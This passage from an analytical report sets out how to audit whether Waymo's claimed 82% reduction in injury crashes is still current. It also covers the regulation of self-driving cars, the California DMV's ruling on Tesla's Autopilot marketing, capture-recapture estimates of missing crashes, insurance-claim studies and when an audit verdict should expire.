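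*Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the committee responsible would reach agreement. A separate framework for automated commercial vehicles, part of a large transport bill, had passed its own committee 62 to 2.

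### Advertising a safety record

Advertising law applies to claims about a car regardless of who approved the car, even when the claim is a product name. On December 16, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had used "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). Tesla used both names for Level 2 systems.

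The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to make clear that a driver must supervise. It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

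Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports the department's finding that the cars were unable to drive themselves when Tesla ran the advertisements and still can't. The second half of that finding required current evidence. But the decision came 25 months after the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, even though it concerned what the cars can do, which an engineer can establish from the manual. Deciding whether Tesla's cars really have "9x fewer" major collisions would require mileage, crash definitions and a fair human benchmark, and the software would have changed many times before a ruling.

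The main US rule on numerical claims comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. Under its long-standing policy, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the advertisement implies a particular kind of proof, such as a scientific study, the advertiser must have that proof. The advertiser doesn't have to publish the evidence, but the agency can demand to see it.

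The policy sets no maximum age for the evidence. A company might advertise in 2026 that its cars "are" 80% safer, based on crashes up to 2024. It would have a basis for the percentage in that period, but arguably not for saying the figure still holds, especially if it has since replaced the software or expanded to new cities. The company could argue that nothing important has changed, and its own indicators are the best evidence for or against that. An advertisement that gives the dates, places and type of crash avoids most of the problem, because it claims only what the data show.

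## An audit that checks whether a claim is current

Waymo published its 82% figure in September 2026. By December, the figure may no longer describe the cars on the road. An auditor can check in nine steps whether it does. Two published guides to judging safety data cover several of these steps, but neither limits how old the evidence may be.

### Two guides without an expiry date

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, gives fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash records of driverless cars with a benchmark. Researchers should count the same kinds of crash on both sides, describe the fleet they studied, and be careful about using results for minor crashes to predict severe ones. If they can't remove a bias, they should show how much the result depends on it or choose the assumption that makes the driverless cars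 look worse.

Under the checklist, researchers should also state the period that each data source covers and how often new data appear. But none of the fifteen recommendations sets a maximum age for the data or defines when a conclusion is out of date. That makes sense for research about the past, but it leaves a gap when a company uses such research to describe its cars today. An international standard that builds on the checklist is in preparation and could fill this gap.

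Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often treat data collected for regulators as if someone had designed them for comparing systems. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. It has five parts:

- what the measured event is supposed to show about the system
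- the miles or other exposure behind the count
- the conditions to which the claim applies
- how events get into the data
- who controls the data and the choice of comparison

Their most useful advice is to write down the claim before looking at any data, then work out what evidence it needs. People usually start with the available data and end up with whatever claim it seems to support.

None of the contract's five parts requires a data cut-off date, although Lin and colleagues note that California changed its reporting rules, so comparisons across the change need care. An auditor could add a cut-off date to the conditions, because driving in Phoenix in 2026 is different from driving there in 2024. The contract also contains no tests, and Lin and colleagues call it conceptual.

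### The nine steps

| Step | Evidence needed | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim out in full | The announcement and the description of the method | Can a stranger tell which system, places, outcome, period, miles and comparison it covers? | A missing part could change the answer |
| 2. Save dated copies of every input | Data files, web pages and outside records | Can a second person open exactly what the first one used? | An input has changed or disappeared |
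| 3. Recompute the result | Crash counts, miles and benchmark | Does the answer match the published one, allowing for rounding? | A difference that nobody can explain |
| 4. Check the age of the system data and the benchmark separately | The last date in each | Could a plausible change since then reverse the conclusion? | It could, or a date is unknown and matters |
| 5. Isolate the latest period and version | Crashes and miles for each | Do the newest data support the claim by themselves? | Their 95% interval includes the human rate |
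| 6. Look for missing events | Police, hospital or insurance records | What share of the outside records is in the company's list? | Enough are missing to overturn the claim |
| 7. Vary the doubtful assumptions | A plausible range for each | Does the conclusion survive the worst values, singly and together? | It reverses |
| 8. Collect fresh labels | A random sample of recent cases | What error rate do people find when they check blind? | Its upper limit is above the claimed rate |
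| 9. State a verdict, an expiry date and the events that force a new audit | The results so far | Would a reader know when to stop relying on it? | The verdict is open-ended |

The auditor should set the period and the failure limits before seeing any results. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, writing as Waymo employees, warn that as a fleet's data grow, an analyst can divide them in more ways and is more likely to find a subset that gives the desired answer. The warning applies equally to critics who pick the company's worst quarter.

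### Waymo's injury claim on December 1, 2026

Waymo's announcement describes "an 82% reduction compared to human drivers". The earlier seven-part table contains the full claim except for the two adjustments to the human rate, for district and for unreported crashes. The start date and the year of the human data are still uncertain, but only the year could matter much.

Next, the auditor saves the safety page, the release notes, the federal crash file and Waymo's four data files. Each copy needs a date and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This helps even with a well-kept site. A Waymo page partly in Chinese gives the mileage through March 2026, so two people could both cite Waymo's safety page and disagree by 50 million miles.

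The four files allow outsiders to check a good deal of the claim.

| Waymo's public file | Outsiders can check | Outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in each city | The total, and the growth since the last release | Whether the cars drove those miles, or which software drove them |
| List of crashes | Each crash against the federal report with the same number | Crashes that Waymo never reported, and internal records used to judge injuries |
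| Crash counts and comparisons | The rates, intervals and percentages, with and without the corrections | Whether the national figure for unreported crashes fits each city |
| Miles and human crashes by district | The weighting, and the human crashes against state records | How Waymo divided its miles among districts |

The city rates and mileages on the safety page are enough to reproduce the 82%, as the earlier calculation showed.

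The crash types in the page's injury breakdown add up to 167 Waymo crashes, 15 fewer than the roughly 182 that the overall rate implies. The missing 15 may be head-on collisions, which the breakdown for airbag crashes lists but the injury breakdown doesn't. An auditor can quickly check this by counting crash types in the downloadable list. Either way, the headline uses the higher total, so the discrepancy doesn't make Waymo look safer.

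The auditor should also be able to use the list to check whether Waymo's outcomes reflect updated reports. Waymo says in a footnote to its method description that the outcomes come from "initial data submitted" to the regulator, but in 2024 it counted an injury that appeared only in the third version of a report. The list gives each report's version number, so the auditor can look for crashes where the federal file now has a newer version with a worse injury.

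On December 1, the crash data are 154 days old. If the fleet kept its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, it has driven about 86 million miles since the cut-off, almost a quarter of all its driverless miles. The human data are almost four years old if they date from 2022. Part of that delay is unavoidable because state crash databases often come out months or years after the year they cover, as Scanlon and colleagues note in the checklist. Waymo could reduce the rest by using more recent data, but its advantage is so large that neither dataset's age reverses the conclusion.

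The latest quarter also passes. Subtracting the March release from the June release gave 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles. At the June human rates for each city, human drivers would have had about 202 over the same distance, so Waymo had 87% fewer, with a 95% interval from 80% to 91%. This is stronger evidence about Waymo's current safety than the pooled 82%, which Waymo had already reported for data through December 2025.

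An outside auditor can't separate the latest software version's results from those of earlier versions. The Waymo release notes of 2025 describe every column in the four files, and none gives the software version or vehicle type. The federal reports have a field for the version, but an auditor can't calculate a version's crash rate without knowing how many miles it drove. The audit has to record this part as "not checkable" rather than as a pass.

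### Estimating the crashes that nobody listed

Waymo considers it "highly unlikely" that its data are missing any injury or airbag crash. An auditor can test this by checking its data against a second list, such as police reports of crashes involving Waymo cars.

Suppose a company's list has 100 injury crashes, the police list has 50, and 45 are on both. The company therefore recorded 90% of the crashes that the police knew about. If it recorded 90% of all the others too, the true total is 100/0.9, or about 111. Chapman's formula is a version of this calculation that works better with small numbers. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ crashes on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimated total is

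$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{101 \times 51}{46} - 1 \approx 111$$

Together, the two lists contain 105 different crashes, and about six more are probably on neither. The usual 95% interval for the total has an upper limit of about 118.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every crash has the same chance of getting onto a given list. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash narratives, cites a review by Hook and Regal that identifies these as the assumptions that fail most often. In road crashes they usually fail together, because serious crashes attract far more attention than minor ones, which may go unnoticed.

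For example, suppose there were really 160 crashes. Forty were serious, and all appear on both lists. The other 120 were minor. The company recorded half of these and the police recorded one twelfth, independently of each other.

| | Company's list | Police list | On both | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Minor | 60 | 10 | 5 | 120 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 45 | 160 |

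The bottom row has the same 100, 50 and 45, so the formula again gives 111, which is 49 crashes too low. The serious crashes make the lists overlap heavily, so the company's list looks far more complete than it is. Applying the formula to serious and minor crashes separately gives about 151, which is much closer.

This pattern is realistic. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) cites an analysis of studies from thirteen countries, which found that official statistics included almost all deaths but a much smaller share of slight injuries.

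Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If drivers who settle directly with the company tend not to call the police, the lists will overlap less than independent lists would. With 30 crashes in common instead of 45, the estimate rises from 111 to 165. Clerical errors can also raise the estimate, to 125 if wrong dates hide five of the 45 matches.

For Waymo, the first kind of dependence is more likely. The company is unlikely to miss a crash serious enough to bring the police, so an estimate from these two lists would probably be too low. In the federal file, Jang found 139 groups of reports in which Waymo and the transport company Transdev had both reported the same crash. That overlap would be nearly useless for estimating how many crashes both missed, because the two companies probably learn of most crashes from the same cars.

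An auditor could run a simpler test that doesn't require estimating the total. For Waymo's reduction to be below 75%, its list would have to be missing about 74 injury crashes in addition to the 182 it has, and so contain only 71% of them. In that case, if the auditor took 100 police-recorded injury crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, about 29 should be missing from the list. If all 100 were there, the auditor could be 95% confident that the list lacks at most 3% of the injury crashes that police record. Waymo gives the date and location of each crash, so matching is feasible, although crashes from the summer of 2025 have no zip code because the federal form left it out until September of that year.

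Police records can miss serious injuries too. *Counting the Uncounted* describes a linkage study which found that police records in New Zealand included fewer than two thirds of the vehicle occupants who went to hospital after a crash. Hospital records would make a good third list if they identified the car involved.

### Insurance claims as another record

People who are hurt or whose cars are damaged in a crash often file an insurance claim, so insurers have a record of crashes that doesn't come from the federal reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, has used such claims in two studies of Waymo.

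The first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. The second study covered 25 million miles and added a comparison with newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), which often have features such as automatic braking.

| Human drivers compared with Waymo | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
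|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of newer cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the same four percentages. The second row is important because it addresses the possible criticism that Waymo only outperforms old cars. Newer cars had fewer claims, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's advantage.

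The insurance studies count third-party liability claims, which people make against the driver or company they hold responsible. If a driver hits a waiting Waymo taxi from behind, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer, but Waymo's own comparison counts the crash regardless of fault. The 92% and 82% figures therefore measure different things. The insurance studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause injuries, but they can't confirm the exact size of the reduction in injury crashes.

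The two studies are also less independent than Swiss Re's involvement suggests. At least two of the first study's six authors, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, work for Waymo, and Waymo describes the second study as a collaboration. An insurer has its own reason to get the answer right, because it loses money if it underprices a risk, but only Waymo knows how far its cars drove.

The age of the data is a bigger problem for a current claim. Waymo's fleet passed 25 million driverless miles in the second half of 2024, so the larger study probably ends about two years before December 2026 and covers roughly 9% of the miles in the June claim. A new insurer study that matched individual insurance claims with Waymo's crash list would be much more useful to an auditor than another comparison of rates.

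### How far the 82% can move

The three most doubtful numbers in the comparison all concern human drivers: the correction for unreported crashes, the weighting by district and the year of the data. An auditor can change each one in the direction less favorable to Waymo.

| Assumption | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
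| No weighting by district | 2.92 | 77% |
| Human drivers now have 20% fewer crashes | 3.02 | 78% |
| All three changes | 1.59 | 58% |

(The third row assumes that weighting still raises the human rate by 29%, as it did when Waymo introduced it in 2024. The current files should give the exact effect.)

The last row is deliberately harsh, since people do leave injury crashes unreported and Waymo's taxis do drive in busier districts. If Waymo's list also lacked a tenth of its injury crashes, the reduction would still be 53%. The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers therefore passes this step easily. The 82% figure is less secure, and an auditor who has to quote one number should give the range with it.

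### Fresh labels for crashes and driving errors

The most important label in a crash record is whether the crash hurt anyone. Someone who hasn't seen Waymo's labels could check a random sample of the crashes listed as harmless against the police reports and federal forms. If none of 300 such crashes involved an injury, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the crashes listed as harmless are mislabelled. If the list has 2,000 crashes, up to 20 could still have caused injuries, and counting them would lower the reduction from 82% to 80%.

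An auditor who uses a language model to read the reports should also test the model. Jang did this by making controlled edits to 50 crash narratives. When an edit added something that should make a crash reportable to the police, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, the model raised its rating in at least 94% of cases. When an edit added or changed something irrelevant, such as the company's name, the rating should have stayed the same, but it did so only 82% of the time. A model with that weakness can sort thousands of reports for a person to check, but it shouldn't decide the final count.

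Crash labels can't reveal a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the auditor should also observe how the cars drive. Observers riding on a random sample of school buses could count the Waymo cars they meet and how many of them pass illegally. For a sign reader, this step is the survey of random places described earlier, and it provides most of the evidence.

### Access and independence

The people who can see the most data usually work for the company whose claim is in question. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. They don't want to exclude companies, because nobody else has the mileage and the detailed logs. They recommend that companies disclose how they collect and analyse their data, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can.

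The June claim has had some outside scrutiny. Anonymous journal reviewers approved the method in papers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, but they did not review Waymo's use of it on the 271.3 million miles in the June release. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result for injuries with its own method, but two of its researchers, Teoh and Kidd, co-wrote the RAVE checklist with four Waymo employees and others. This collaboration is no reason to distrust them, since few people know this field. But an error in their shared thinking, such as the choice of crashes per mile as the measure, could appear in both results.

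Waymo also cites a third-party audit of its Remote Assistance programme, in which staff answer questions from cars in confusing situations. The company says the auditors found that the programme follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous. The audit covers how the programme works but not the crash count, the mileage or the human benchmark, so it adds no support to the injury claim. It is also limited evidence about remote assistance, because a programme can follow best practice and still give a car a wrong answer, as happened with the Austin school bus in January 2026.

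The most valuable audit would check Waymo's mileage, which no outsider can verify. An auditor with access could pick a few hundred cars at random and compare their odometers with the company's records. The auditor would need to publish only the average difference, so Waymo couldn't reasonably object that the audit would reveal trade secrets.

A partial check is possible without access to the company's data. Jang compared how often driverless cars hit another vehicle with how often they were hit, using the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among human drivers the two are equally common. The driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, with a 95% interval from about one in four to one in twenty. The method uses the crashes in which the driverless car was hit as a stand-in for mileage, so it needs no figures from the company.

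The stand-in is questionable, though. If driverless cars brake more abruptly than people do, others will hit them more often, and the ratio will make them look safer than they are. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo think such methods are probably unsuitable for driverless cars, because the software controls all of the driving and may affect every type of crash. Their objection is reasonable, and the ratio can't replace a mileage audit. But abrupt braking alone is unlikely to produce a ratio of one to eight, and Jang found no sign of that bias in how the cars were moving when struck.

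Who pays for the audit and who can block its publication matter as much as the data. If Waymo does both and also chooses the auditor, the auditor gains access but loses independence. A regulator or a group of insurers could choose the auditor instead and guarantee the right to publish a bad result. At present, outsiders rely on Waymo to share its mileage voluntarily. The insurance institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion (IIHS).

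### The verdict and its expiry date

As of December 1, 2026, the public data support the claim for the period it covers. Through June, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on surface streets in the five metropolitan areas, and the reduction is more than half even under harsh assumptions. The claim probably still holds there, because the newest quarter was at least as good as the years before it. The data don't establish the exact 82% figure, how safe the current software is by itself, or anything about freeways or newly opened cities. These conclusions assume the mileage figures are correct.

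The verdict should expire when newer data ought to be available. Since 2024, Waymo has usually published each set of figures between 67 and 98 days after the period ended. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) shows that the figures through September 2025 were out by December 16. The figures through September 2026 should therefore appear by January 6, 2027, a sensible expiry date. If they don't, the June claim will still be true of its own period, but nobody should still call it current.

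Some events should force a new audit before then.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A quarter with 50 or more injury crashes in about 51 million miles | The latest period, by city and crash type |
| A major software change, or a new vehicle carrying riders | The latest version, with Waymo's help |
| A change in the federal reporting rules | The recomputed result and the search for missing crashes |
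| A new human benchmark | Earlier releases, using the same benchmark |
| A recall or federal investigation | Fresh observations of the driving error concerned |

The limit of 50 comes from the Poisson distribution. At Waymo's pooled rate, the fleet would average about 34 injury crashes over 51 million miles, and it would reach 50 by chance in less than 1% of quarters. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off about 99% of the time. Even then, Waymo's cars would have about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the alarm is a reason to investigate and doesn't show that the cars have become worse than people. The limit has to rise as the fleet drives more.

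NHTSA opened its recall query about school buses in November 2026, so one of these events has already happened. The query doesn't change the injury count, but an auditor needs recent counts of violations and encounters before saying the cars now stop reliably for school buses.
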